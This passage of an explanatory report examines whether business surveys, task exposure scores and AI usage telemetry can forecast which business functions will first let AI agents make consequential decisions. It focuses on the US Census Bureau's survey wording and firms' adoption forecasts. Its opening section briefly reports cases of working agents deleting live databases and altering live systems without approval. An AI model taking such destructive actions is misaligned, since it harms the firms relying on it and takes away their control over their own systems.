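# Can business surveys, exposure scores and usage data predict where autonomous AI agents arrive first?

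## What would have to be predicted, and the three kinds of evidence

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or moving money, while a chatbot without such tools only produces text. Firms use both, and statistical offices, researchers and AI companies all collect data on where firms use AI or could use it. A forecaster would like to use these data to predict which parts of a business will first let agents make important decisions, but hardly anyone collects them for that purpose.

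At a hypothetical retailer with a few hundred employees, the marketing staff ask a chatbot for product descriptions, then rewrite and publish them themselves. In the IT department, an agent monitors the web shop's servers and, when something looks wrong, changes the live system's settings without asking anyone. Staff can throw away a bad product description, but a bad change to the live system can take the shop offline or destroy its records. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, mentions real cases of working agents deleting live databases.

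A business survey will usually record both departments as "uses AI". The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) acknowledges in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) that its own survey's headline measure "treats all reported uses as equivalent", whether a firm has dabbled in AI or built it into production.

### Agents, functions and delegation

Researchers have not settled on a definition of an agent. The one above follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents built on the AI company's models. This definition is practical because tool use is recorded, so anyone with access to the records can count tool calls, which are single uses of a tool, such as one edit to a file. Stein separates tools that only read or analyse from action tools, which change something outside the agent.

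Autonomy is how far an agent acts without human instruction or approval at each step. As Stein points out, it depends on how people set the agent up, not on which tools it has. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch to automatic approval, which greatly increases its autonomy without changing the model or the tools. A list of the AI products a firm has bought is therefore weak evidence of how much freedom the firm gives them.

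Delegation means letting an agent decide and act without a person approving the decision beforehand. Anthropic describes experienced users who stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, ready to interrupt it. This is delegation because the agent's actions take effect before anyone has judged them. Anthropic argues that it can also be effective oversight, which may well be true.

A business function is a kind of work inside a firm, such as sales, finance, IT or human resources. It is different from the firm's industry, so a bank in the finance industry also has a human resources function. Statistical offices divide functions differently. The questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) lists 15 functions, including separate ones for customer service, human resources and information technology. Ireland's version of the EU-wide survey, the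 CSO's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), lists seven purposes. It puts customer-support chatbots under marketing or sales and the screening of job candidates under business administration. Its only category for IT work is security, so the retailer's server agent, which clearly fits the American form, has no place on the Irish one.

### A legal definition of a decision that matters

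A consequential decision is one that is costly or hard to reverse, or that seriously affects a person, a firm's money or its systems. Borderline cases are open to dispute under this definition. For decisions about people, Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) provides a more definite test. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them.

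*Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), by the EU's data protection regulators in the Article 29 Working Party, explains both halves of the test. When someone applies for a loan online, the decision is solely automated if an algorithm makes it and the applicant receives the answer without any meaningful human assessment first, but not if a bank employee decides using a profile produced by software. The human assessment must be more than a token check, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. The regulators' examples of significant effects include decisions on credit, jobs, health services and university admission, as well as the cancellation of a contract or the denial of a housing benefit. A typical targeted advert does not have a significant effect, but an advert for high-interest loans may if it is repeatedly aimed at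 someone in financial difficulty.

The Article 29 Working Party reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a firm relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. The Working Party gives the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for a post and may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. The rule therefore makes it harder to delegate hiring and lending decisions to software, but still allows it in some cases. According to Eduverse's legal reference page *Automated individual decision-making*, the rule remains in force in the EU, while the UK has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D.

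It can be hard to tell where in a process a decision was made. A German lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed, ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the automatic calculation of a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an employee who clicks "approve" on everything an agent proposes has in substance delegated the decisions to it, though the firm could truthfully tell a surveyor that a human approves each step.

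Article 22 only partly fits the forecasting problem. It protects individuals, so it does not necessarily cover an agent that wipes a company's database or wires its money to the wrong supplier. It also applies to software that is not an agent, since the regulators count fines issued purely on speed-camera evidence as automated decisions.

### Three meanings of "first"

Forecasters who agree on all these terms can still disagree about which function came first. One may mean the function where agents arrived earliest, with arrival defined as the point at which a stated share of firms delegate consequential decisions to agents in that function. Another may mean the function with the most delegated decisions, and a third the function with the largest share of its decisions delegated. The table below shows an invented sector of 100 firms in which arrival means that ten firms delegate.

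| Function | Tenth firm delegates in | Firms delegating in December | Consequential decisions in December | Taken by agents | Share taken by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | March | 12 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| IT | June | 40 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 10% |
| Human resources | September | 25 | 2,000 | 800 | 40% |

Finance is first by date, IT by number and human resources by share. The date depends on the threshold. If arrival means 20 firms instead of ten, finance has not arrived by December. The share depends on how firms are weighted. Suppose the 12 firms that delegate in finance employ half of the sector's workers. Finance's share is then 12% if each firm counts once (a firm-weighted average) and 50% if each firm counts by its number of employees (an employment-weighted average).

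Which of these meanings to use depends on the purpose. A regulator who wants rules in place before delegation spreads needs the date. The count of decisions is a better guide to the number of accidents to expect, although error rates also differ between functions. A job applicant who wonders whether a person will read the application cares about the share.

### Surveys, exposure scores and telemetry

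Official surveys are the oldest of the three kinds of evidence. A statistical office puts the same questions to a sample of firms and weights the answers to represent the business population. Because the sample includes firms that use no AI, the office can calculate an adoption rate, the share of firms that say they use AI, whatever the purpose. Repeated surveys can also show when a change happened, and some include questions about the future. The U.S. Census Bureau, for example, asks firms in which functions they expect to use AI during the next six months. The answers depend heavily on the wording. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services". Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this phrase left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. The Bureau now asks about "any business function". The retailer could have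 answered "no" about its marketing department under the old wording and "yes" under the new, even if the department's use of AI had not changed.

To produce task exposure scores, researchers list the tasks in each occupation, often using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and rate how much of each task AI could do or speed up. They then combine the ratings into a score for the occupation. Because the scores do not depend on anyone having tried AI, they can cover work that agents have not reached, which is an advantage in a forecast. But they measure potential rather than actual use, so drafting contracts can score high even if a lawyer reads every line before a contract goes out, or if the firm has never bought the software. The forecaster also has to match occupations to business functions, which works tolerably for accountants but badly for secretaries, who work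 in every department.

Usage telemetry is the record an AI provider's systems keep of what its models are used for. Anthropic, for example, took a random sample of tool calls from its public API, the interface through which customers build its models into their own software. Its model Claude then judged from each call's context what kind of work was under way, how risky the action was and whether a person was involved. Telemetry is the most direct evidence of what agents do, but it covers only one provider's customers. Claude also sometimes detected a person where there was none, which makes agents look less autonomous than they are. A customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it, which makes agents look more autonomous than they are. Anthropic also cannot reliably distinguish real actions from tests. Stein counts downloads of agent tools, a related kind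 of record, but a download shows only that someone installed a tool, not that an agent ever ran it.

Each kind of evidence tends to suit one meaning of "first". Surveys count firms, so they suit the earliest date. Telemetry counts actions, so it suits the largest number, though Anthropic acknowledges that it is biased towards work that takes many tool calls in a row, such as software development with its repeated file edits. Fixing one bug may take an agent dozens of calls, while refusing a refund takes one. For the largest share, a forecaster would also need to know how many consequential decisions people still take in each function, which none of the three kinds of evidence shows. An exposure score describes the tasks AI could do, so it doesn't measure AI's share of decisions, although it can look like one.

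### From use to consequential delegation

Getting from an adoption rate to a forecast about agents takes a chain of four links. Firms use AI in the function; that use includes agents; the agents act without prior approval; and the decisions they take this way matter. In numbers, the share of firms that delegate consequential decisions in a function is a product:

share delegating = (share using AI) × (share of those using agents) × (share of those letting agents act without approval) × (share of those where the decisions matter)

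As an invented example, if 60% of firms use AI in marketing and 30% in IT, and the three later shares are 10%, 20% and 5% in marketing and 40%, 50% and 40% in IT, then 0.06% of firms delegate consequential decisions in marketing and 2.4% in IT. Marketing has twice IT's adoption rate but one fortieth of its delegation rate. In general, the function with lower adoption has more delegation when its advantage in the later shares, multiplied together, is proportionally larger than the other function's advantage in adoption. Adoption rates alone are not enough to determine whether this is the case.

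| Evidence | AI in use in the function | Use includes agents | No prior approval | Decisions matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official surveys | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Hardly ever |
| Task exposure scores | No, only potential use | No | No | No |
| Usage telemetry | In part, for one provider's customers | Yes, through tool calls | Inferred from context | Estimated from context |

Surveys cover the start of the chain well but provide little information about the rest. The American form mentions "virtual agents" only as an example of AI and has no question about approval or stakes. The Irish form has a single item for AI used for automating workflows "or assisting in decision-making", so firms tick the same box whether their system acts or advises. Exposure scores measure none of the links, although O*NET separately asks workers how much their decisions affect others, which gives researchers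 a rough measure of stakes. Usage data provides some information about all four links, but it cannot supply the share of all firms that the calculation starts from.

Asking about more of the links does not help much if the answers cannot be joined. *AI Adoption Research*, an early 2025 telephone survey from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, came closer than most. Its interviewers asked which business areas used AI or planned to, whether the firm used "agentic AI", and how much people checked what AI produced. Because these were separate questions about the whole firm, a firm with a chatbot in marketing and an agent in IT would give the same answers whether the chatbot or the agent was the one lightly checked. Follow-up interviews also showed that agentic AI was the technology businesses understood least, so some firms may have answered that question wrongly.

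A forecaster can fill the gaps by combining the adoption rate from a survey with a provider's records of how often agents act without approval. This assumes that the provider's customers resemble the firms in the survey, but firms that build their own agents on a provider's interface are probably further along than most.

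## The US Census Bureau's business survey

The U.S. Census Bureau has asked American firms about AI since autumn 2023 through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The survey is large and frequent, and it measures the first link in the chain, whether firms use AI in a given function.

### How the survey works

Each year the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and divides it into six panels of about 200,000. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so each firm is contacted every 12 weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). This lets the Bureau publish a new adoption rate every two weeks without contacting any firm too often. Consecutive readings therefore come from different firms, and a small dip between them may only reflect differences between the panels. The sample covers businesses with employees and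 receipts of at least $1,000. It leaves out farms, railways, religious organisations and public administration, so the results would miss an agent that decides benefit claims for a government office.

The Bureau has twice added a longer block of questions about AI, which it calls a supplement. The first ran from December 2023 to February 2024 and the second from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026. The Bureau pooled all six panels for the second supplement. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports about 117,000 responses and a response rate of around 10%.

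A sample of this size leaves little random error. If 18% of the responding firms used AI, the figures for individual functions rest on roughly 21,000 firms. The nine in ten firms that did not answer are a larger concern. The Bureau corrects for differences in response between states, sectors and three size classes, but it cannot correct for the possibility that firms interested in AI are more likely to answer. If 18% of all firms use AI, and 12% of users answer compared with 10% of other firms, the survey would show about 21% using AI. The size classes are also broad. The top one starts at 20 employees, so it includes both small building contractors and national banks.

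### What firms reported, function by function

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function during the second supplement. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the rate to 32%. Rates reached 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

Among the firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Bonney and colleagues found the lowest rates in distribution, production and sourcing. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. ActiveCampaign's *Marketing leads every function in AI adoption* puts finance, recruiting and legal work each at less than half of marketing's rate. ActiveCampaign sells marketing software and has an interest in that comparison, so its figure is only a rough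 indication.

These percentages are shares of the firms that use AI, so they have to be multiplied by the adoption rate to give the first term in a forecast. About 9% of all firms used AI in sales and marketing (52% of 18%), 8% in strategy and 7% in IT. Sales and marketing had about 27% more firms using AI than IT did, so IT would have more delegation if the product of its three later shares were over 27% higher than marketing's. In the invented example in the previous section, it was 80 times higher. The real ratio is unknown, but a 27% lead is a weak basis for a forecast.

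Strategy's high ranking is another reason for caution in forecasting. Few firms would let software choose their strategy, so the ranking more likely reflects owners and managers using chatbots to research and write. The answers about employees' tasks are consistent with this. Among firms whose employees used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents.

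We may also learn little about agents from the ranking because the published function shares count each firm once, and most American firms are tiny. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note by a Federal Reserve economist, reports that about 57% of firms have fewer than five employees and 95% have fewer than 50. A business with four employees has to find customers, but it probably has no human resources department and no servers to manage. Giving large firms more weight would probably move IT and human resources up the ranking.

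Bonney and colleagues also report that 66% of firms using AI used it only to augment tasks that employees perform. Of the firms that had used AI to replace tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. So at most 34% of firms using AI had replaced any tasks, and at most about 10% had replaced a moderate or large number. That 10% amounts to less than 2% of all firms.

That is some evidence against widespread delegation, but it is weaker than it looks because the Bureau measured only whether AI replaces a person's task, and not whether a person approves its actions. A programmer whose agent edits files and runs code unsupervised for half an hour may well say that AI "enhances" the job, because they still have it. Conversely, software that drafts every invoice may have replaced a clerk's task even though a manager approves each invoice before it goes out.

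### The questionnaire, item by item

The supplement's AI questions run from item 23 to item 35 of the form.

| Item | What the Bureau asks | Bearing on delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Did the business use AI in any function in the past two weeks? | "Virtual agents" is one of the examples |
| 24 | Did it use AI in each of 15 functions in the past six months? | Shows where, but not how |
| 25 | Did AI perform a task an employee used to do, supplement an employee's task or introduce a new one? | The closest item to delegation |
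| 26 | Did AI take over a small, moderate or large number of tasks? | Counts tasks, whatever their importance |
| 27 | Did AI take over operations from existing software or equipment? | May catch agents that replace older automation |
| 28 | Did AI raise or lower total employment? | Indirect |
| 29 | What did the business change in order to use AI? | Indirect; "new workflows" could include agents |
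| 30 | Did employees use AI to assist with work tasks? | Presumes that a person does the task |
| 31 | Did employees use generative AI? | The same |
| 32 | For which tasks did they use it? | The same |
| 33 | Does the business expect to use AI in the next six months? | None |
| 34 | In which of the 15 functions? | Shows where, but not how |
| 35 | Why does it not plan to use AI? | Offers legal limits, cost and immaturity as reasons |

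The form does not ask about approval, autonomy or stakes. Its mention of "virtual agents" does not fill that gap, because the phrase was an established name for customer-service chatbots well before AI companies began selling agents that take actions. The form's definition of AI includes "decision-making" among the tasks such systems can perform, so a lender with an automatic credit model would count as an AI user, but it could not report on the form that the model makes the lending decisions.

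As with the British government's telephone survey, a statistician cannot link the answers to each other. At item 25, the hypothetical retailer would tick both that AI supplemented a task (the product descriptions) and that AI performed a task an employee used to do (the server agent). Both ticks apply to the whole firm, so they do not show which task was in which department.

The Bureau's researchers could partly get around this by using individual responses. If a firm uses AI in only one function, its answers about replaced tasks probably refer to that function. Comparing such firms across functions would give a rough ranking of where AI replaces work, though these firms are unlikely to be the furthest along with agents. The Bureau could address the problem more directly by asking firms, for each function, whether AI acts without an employee's prior approval.

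Item 28, on employment, produced the most reassuring answers. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares the two supplements. In the first, 2.8% of responding firms said AI had increased their employment and 2.6% said it had decreased it. Two years later, the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%. Reported adoption had grown a great deal in between, partly because the Bureau had broadened its definition of use. But employment is a poor proxy for delegation, because the retailer can hand its live servers to an agent without dismissing anyone.

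One person must answer the survey's questions for "all locations, subsidiaries, and divisions" of a business. A café owner can do this easily, but at a company with thousands of employees, the person who opens the Bureau's email may not know what the IT department has allowed AI agents to do. The Bureau was evidently aware of this problem. Its *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024), a script for testing draft questions on real respondents, told interviewers to ask respondents what "business functions" meant to them, whether they would have consulted records or colleagues, and whether someone else would have been a better person to answer.

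Employees used AI for work in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function. Part of the difference may arise because the first figure covers six months and the second covers two weeks. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also describes workers using AI that their firm hasn't formally adopted, as well as the reverse. A firm's answer about its functions may leave out an agent that an employee set up privately, and nobody in management would have decided how much freedom to give that agent.

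### What replaced the list of technologies

The earlier supplement had a different gap. *Proposed Supplement Questions*, the draft for 2023–24, listed 18 technologies for firms to tick, including "virtual agents or chat bots" and "decision management systems". The second term usually means software that applies rules or statistical models to routine business decisions, such as whether to pay an insurance claim. The draft also included a question on whether AI would "automate and replace" work or only support it, with three degrees of automation.

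Decision management systems were the most useful entry on the list for forecasting delegation because they are directly connected to decisions, unlike most uses of generative AI. But the 2023–24 draft had no question about which business function used each technology, so a firm that ticked this entry could have been using such a system for insurance claims or for warehouse stock levels.

In July 2025 the Bureau told the government office that approves its surveys that two new items, one on AI techniques and one on business functions, would replace the list to "enhance conceptual clarity and response quality" (U.S. Census Bureau, *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub*, 2025). The questionnaire has the item on functions but no list of techniques. Generative AI is the only kind of AI that firms can report separately.

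The Bureau had good reason to be unhappy with the old list. A firm whose staff used a single chatbot could correctly tick six of the 18 entries: large language models, natural language processing, machine learning, deep learning, neural networks and chatbots. Many respondents could hardly have known which of these applied. But while the 2023–24 draft covered what kind of AI a firm used, the 2025–26 form instead covers where the firm uses it. Since neither covers both, a forecaster can't use either one to find out how many firms have an automatic decision system in finance.

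The Bureau also changed the list of functions before sending the survey to firms. A draft from December 2024 listed 14 functions, with production of goods and provision of services combined into one, and asked respondents to tick those that applied. The final form separates the two and requires "yes", "no" or "don't know" for each of 15 functions. This is an improvement because an empty box could mean either that the firm doesn't use AI for that function or that the respondent doesn't know.

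### The change of wording in November 2025

On 17 November 2025, the Bureau changed its regular question from whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether they used it in any business function. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, puts the measured adoption rate at 10% in September and 17.3% in November. A government shutdown had stopped the survey in between, so no firms answered both versions at the same time. Some of the 7.3-point rise could be real growth, but only a small part. Adoption had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, and two more months at that pace would add about 0.7 points.

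The effect varied greatly between industries. Allen compares five and finds the largest relative increase in manufacturing and the smallest in professional services, which include lawyers, accountants and engineers. The note gives each increase both in points and as a percentage, so the approximate levels can be calculated from the two figures.

| Industry | Old wording | New wording | Rise in points | Rise in per cent |
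|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% | 7.5 | 159% |
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% | 10.6 | 47% |

The likely reason is that manufacturers took "producing goods" to mean work on the factory floor. A manufacturer that used AI only in its accounts department would have answered "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one. A law firm produces its service by reading and writing documents, so the old question already covered most of its relevant AI use. Professional services had nearly five times the adoption rate of manufacturing under the old question, and less than three times under the new one. Ranking industries by their growth across the change would therefore have made manufacturing adoption seem to speed up suddenly, mostly because the question had changed.

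The old wording of the question excluded agents that ran a manufacturer's servers or screened its job applicants. The old series is therefore least informative about the functions that support a business, such as IT, finance and human resources. These include some of the areas where businesses are most likely to delegate consequential work to agents.

The Bureau chose the original, conservative phrase to capture substantial use. It wrote the newer version to cover AI, including generative AI, across a broad range of functions, and cited interest from its data users. Goldschlag illustrates the difficulty of deciding what counts as using AI with two businesses, one whose workers need AI to make what customers pay for and another that has only automated its customer service. The second business may be more interesting for a forecast about agents, and the original question would probably have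 missed it.

Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and expense software, argued that the old question undercounted AI use. The jump in November supports that view if the survey is meant to count any use. Ramp calculates its own index from what firms spend on AI companies' services. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that this index showed more than half of businesses paying for AI in September 2026. Census readings for that month, under the broader wording, were about 24%.

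Ramp's higher figure does not correct the official one, because its index covers only Ramp's own customers, and firms that buy modern expense software are probably quicker than average to buy AI too. The index also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, which should make it lower than a survey of all use. That it is still twice as high suggests that Ramp's customers differ greatly from the businesses in the official survey.

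Payment data have one advantage over survey answers, which is that they record a firm's AI purchases even if nobody at the firm thinks of the product as AI. But an invoice from an AI company does not show which department used the service, whether it ran an agent or who approved the agent's actions. Spending data could therefore show when AI arrived in an industry, but not which business functions use agents.

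### Why surveys found 18%, 41% and 78%

Allen compares three American surveys from the end of 2025 whose AI adoption rates seem to conflict. The Census survey found that 18% of firms used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey, a survey of individuals, found that 41% of the workforce used generative AI for their job. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior executives, put 78% of the labour force at firms that had adopted AI.

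All three could in principle be true at once. For example, an invented economy might have 100 firms and 6,000 workers, with nearly all the large firms and few of the small ones using AI.

| | Small firms | Large firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Workers per firm | 10 | 510 | |
| Workers | 900 | 5,100 | 6,000 |
| Firms using AI | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Workers at those firms | 90 | 4,590 | 4,680 |
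| Workers who use AI themselves | 50 | 2,410 | 2,460 |

In this example, 18 of 100 firms use AI, or 18%. Those firms employ 4,680 of the 6,000 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 78%. Slightly more than half of their workers use AI themselves, or 41% of the whole workforce. The three figures describe the same economy and differ only in the unit the statistician counts.

In the real economy, weighting by employment explains only about a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%. Allen thought that the different samples and higher adoption at large firms together probably accounted for a considerable share of it. The Bureau's researchers have since published an employment-weighted rate of 32% from their own survey. Weighting therefore closes 14 of the 60 points, and the other 46 need another explanation.

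Differences in the questions must explain part of the remaining gap. The Atlanta Fed's executives could choose among seven categories of AI, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing. The employment-weighted rate for text generation with large language models alone was 54%. Executives may also know more about their firms than whoever answers the Bureau's email, but they may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI. Allen doubts that ignorance is the main reason for the low Census figure, because most respondents who do not know appear to say so. About 10% to 11% of respondents did at the end of 2025. Firms that had seen the old, narrower Census question might still think that only substantial use counts.

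Adoption rates can be high even when use is very light, because a firm can count as an adopter if an executive consults a chatbot once a week without delegating any work to it. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively used AI, and that executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

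The employment-weighted rate is usually the better guide to how many workers, customers or transactions agents could affect, because a bank with 50,000 employees makes far more decisions than a bakery with five. The firm-weighted rate can stay low even when agents at a few very large companies already handle a large part of a sector's decisions.

### Readings from 2026

Measured adoption rose under the broader wording. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Bureau's figures, shows 17.3% of firms using AI in the two weeks to 16 November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The rate fell from 18.9% in late January to 17.5% in early February before recovering. A single reading means little because the survey uses a different panel every two weeks.

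Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six most recent surveys to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in each size group below 50 employees. Willison also recalls a chart that the investment firm Apollo Global Management published in September 2025, when answers to the narrower question seemed to show adoption slowing at large companies. Within months, answers to the broader question put adoption in that group at around 30% and rising. Adoption may have slowed for AI in production, but that was a poor indicator of AI use in the rest of the business.

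Differences between sectors stayed wide. In the two weeks to 3 May 2026, the Bureau found rates of 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. These rates are by industry, and the supplement's figures by function are not updated fortnightly. Nobody can tell from the regular survey, therefore, whether the growth during 2026 came from more marketing departments writing advertisements or more IT departments running agents.

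The wording changed again in October 2026, this time for political reasons. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The Bureau's question now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly known as AI. The first two readings under the new name were 24.2% and 25.0%, close to the last reading under the old name. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses were unsure whether they used AI, a higher share than before, but no one has established that the renaming caused the increase.

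The Bureau changed the examples in the question at the same time, which makes any effect of the name harder to isolate. The old examples were mostly techniques, such as machine learning and voice recognition. The new ones are mostly uses, such as data analysis, marketing, coding, pricing, quality control and "virtual SI agents for customer service". Respondents may find these easier to recognise. But the only agents now mentioned are for customer service, and the examples don't show that an agent in a firm's finance department also counts.

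The Bureau plans to repeat the supplement with minor changes, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), a summary of the official notice. It also wants to move three AI questions into the regular survey, on the use of generative AI, its effect on the number of employees and its effect on new employees. None of them concerns what AI may do without approval. The Bureau is also considering publishing supplement results more than once a year, which would help show when AI spreads from one function to another.

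## How well firms have predicted their own use of AI

Since September 2023, the Census Bureau has also asked firms whether they expect to use AI during the next six months, so forecasters can now compare many of these expectations with what firms later reported. Highfill and Samuels (2026) made this comparison in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* for the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts.

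### Expected and actual use

Highfill and Samuels compared the share of firms in an industry that expected to use AI within six months with the share that reported using it six months later. If 12% of an industry's firms expect to use AI and 10% later do, the industry's forecast was 2 percentage points too high.

On average, firms' expectations came within 2 points of their actual AI use, according to *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary of the paper. Accuracy varied greatly between industries. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at about the expected rate.

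The trade publication TechInformed reports figures from the start and end of the series. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026.

*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports larger national changes at the start of the series than Highfill and Samuels do, probably because Highfill and Samuels averaged the data differently. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms used AI and 6.3% expected to, but by the end of February 2024 only 5.4% did. In both sets of figures, fewer firms used AI than had expected to.

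Finance firms first overestimated their future use of AI and later underestimated it. In the survey's first months, 6.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI, and they expected a rise of 3.3 points to about 10.2%. Allen reports that the rate grew by 9.3 points, or 127%, in the year to September 2025, which implies that it was about 7.3% in September 2024, roughly 3 points below what firms had expected. At the end of 2025, firms in both finance and professional services expected too little. Lowering the finance industry's later forecasts to correct for its first error would therefore have made them less accurate.

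### Why correct answers can produce an error

The Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Suppose ten firms out of 100 use AI at some point during the six months, but two of them stop well before the end. If all ten had said they would use AI, the survey would show 10% expecting to use it and 8% using it at the end, although every firm was right. Such trials were probably common in the early period, since Bonney and colleagues found that about one in seven firms then using AI did not expect to be using it in the next six months. Some of the early overestimate may therefore come from the different time periods in the two questions.

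Firms that cannot answer push the error in the other direction, making the forecast too low. In the same early data, 22.9% of firms did not know whether they would use AI in the next six months, while only about 6.5% said they would. The expected rate counts only the firms that said yes, so if one in ten of the unsure firms went on to use AI, actual use would exceed the forecast by 2.3 percentage points even if every other firm had predicted correctly. The unsure firms also matter more than their number suggests, since firms that did not know whether they were already using AI had 49 employees on average, compared with 19 at firms that were not using it.

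Because these two biases work in opposite directions, a small national error may partly be luck. For a single industry there is also sampling error. Goldschlag puts the standard errors of the current and expected industry rates at about 1 to 3 points. If each rate has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a 2-point miss in one industry may be sampling error alone.

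### How large a two-point error is

An error of 2 percentage points is fairly small relative to an adoption rate of 20%. It is more than half of the rate in September 2023, when 3.7% of firms used AI, and over a fifth of the rate in mid-2025, when about 9% did.

It is better to compare the forecast error with the amount of change, because a forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than assuming no change. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data*, which contains the figures behind Allen's charts, shows a total rise of about 6 points in two years under the old wording, or 1.5 points every six months. Someone who always predicted no change in the national rate would therefore also have come within 2 points on average. The 2-point average error is not evidence of skill by itself, though the industry forecasts may still be useful because some industries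 changed much faster than the country as a whole.

At the pace of national adoption in the year to September 2025, a 2-point error in forecast AI use puts the predicted date of arrival off by about six months, which is as long as the period the forecast covers.

### Firms against simpler forecasts

Published national figures allow a rough comparison between firms' expectations and two naive forecasts. One assumes that AI use will stay the same, and the other assumes that it will keep growing at its recent rate in percentage points.

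| Forecast made | Use at the time | Use firms expected | Later use | Error, no change | Error, trend | Error, firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 5.4% | −1.7 | – | +0.9 |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 5.7% | −0.3 | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| Early 2025 | 7% | 9% | 9% | −2.0 | −0.8 | about 0 |
| End of 2025 | 18% | 21% | 21% | −3.0 | −1.0 | about 0 |
| Spring 2026 | 20% | 23% | 24.6% | −4.6 | −2.6 | −1.6 |

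The figures for the first two forecasts come from Bonney and colleagues, except the later use rate of 5.7%, which is derived from Allen's growth figures for the year to September 2025. For early 2025, Allen reports that about 9% of firms planned to use AI and that adoption had met this expectation by the end of June. The starting rate of 7% comes from the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). For the end of 2025, the starting and expected rates come from the Federal Reserve's data, and the outcome comes from TechInformed. For spring 2026, the table uses the top of the U.S. Census Bureau's ranges for December to May, so the true errors may be larger. The outcome is the Census Bureau's reading for the two weeks to 4 October.

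The trend forecast for February 2024 continues the monthly growth since September 2023. The forecasts for early 2025 and the end of 2025 add half of the previous year's growth, and the forecast for spring 2026 repeats the 2-point rise since December.

Firms predicted their own use of AI better on average than either naive forecast. Over the five periods, they missed by an average of 0.7 points, compared with 2.3 points for the no-change forecast. Over the four periods with a trend forecast, they missed by 0.6 points and the trend forecast missed by 1.5. Firms did worse than a naive forecast only in 2024, when adoption almost stopped growing for half a year and the no-change forecast was nearly perfect. However, five rounded comparisons are limited evidence. They also leave out the short period in which Highfill and Samuels found adoption running ahead of expectations, so a complete series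 might be less favourable to firms.

Goldschlag offers different and, in some ways, more convincing evidence. In August 2024, the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb while actual use stayed on its earlier trend. Actual use began to rise faster at the beginning of 2025, about when firms had said it would. Neither naive forecast could have predicted that acceleration, because it was not yet visible in the adoption rate. This is only one turning point, but it suggests that firms' survey answers contain information about their plans.

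### Forecasts lost to the new wording

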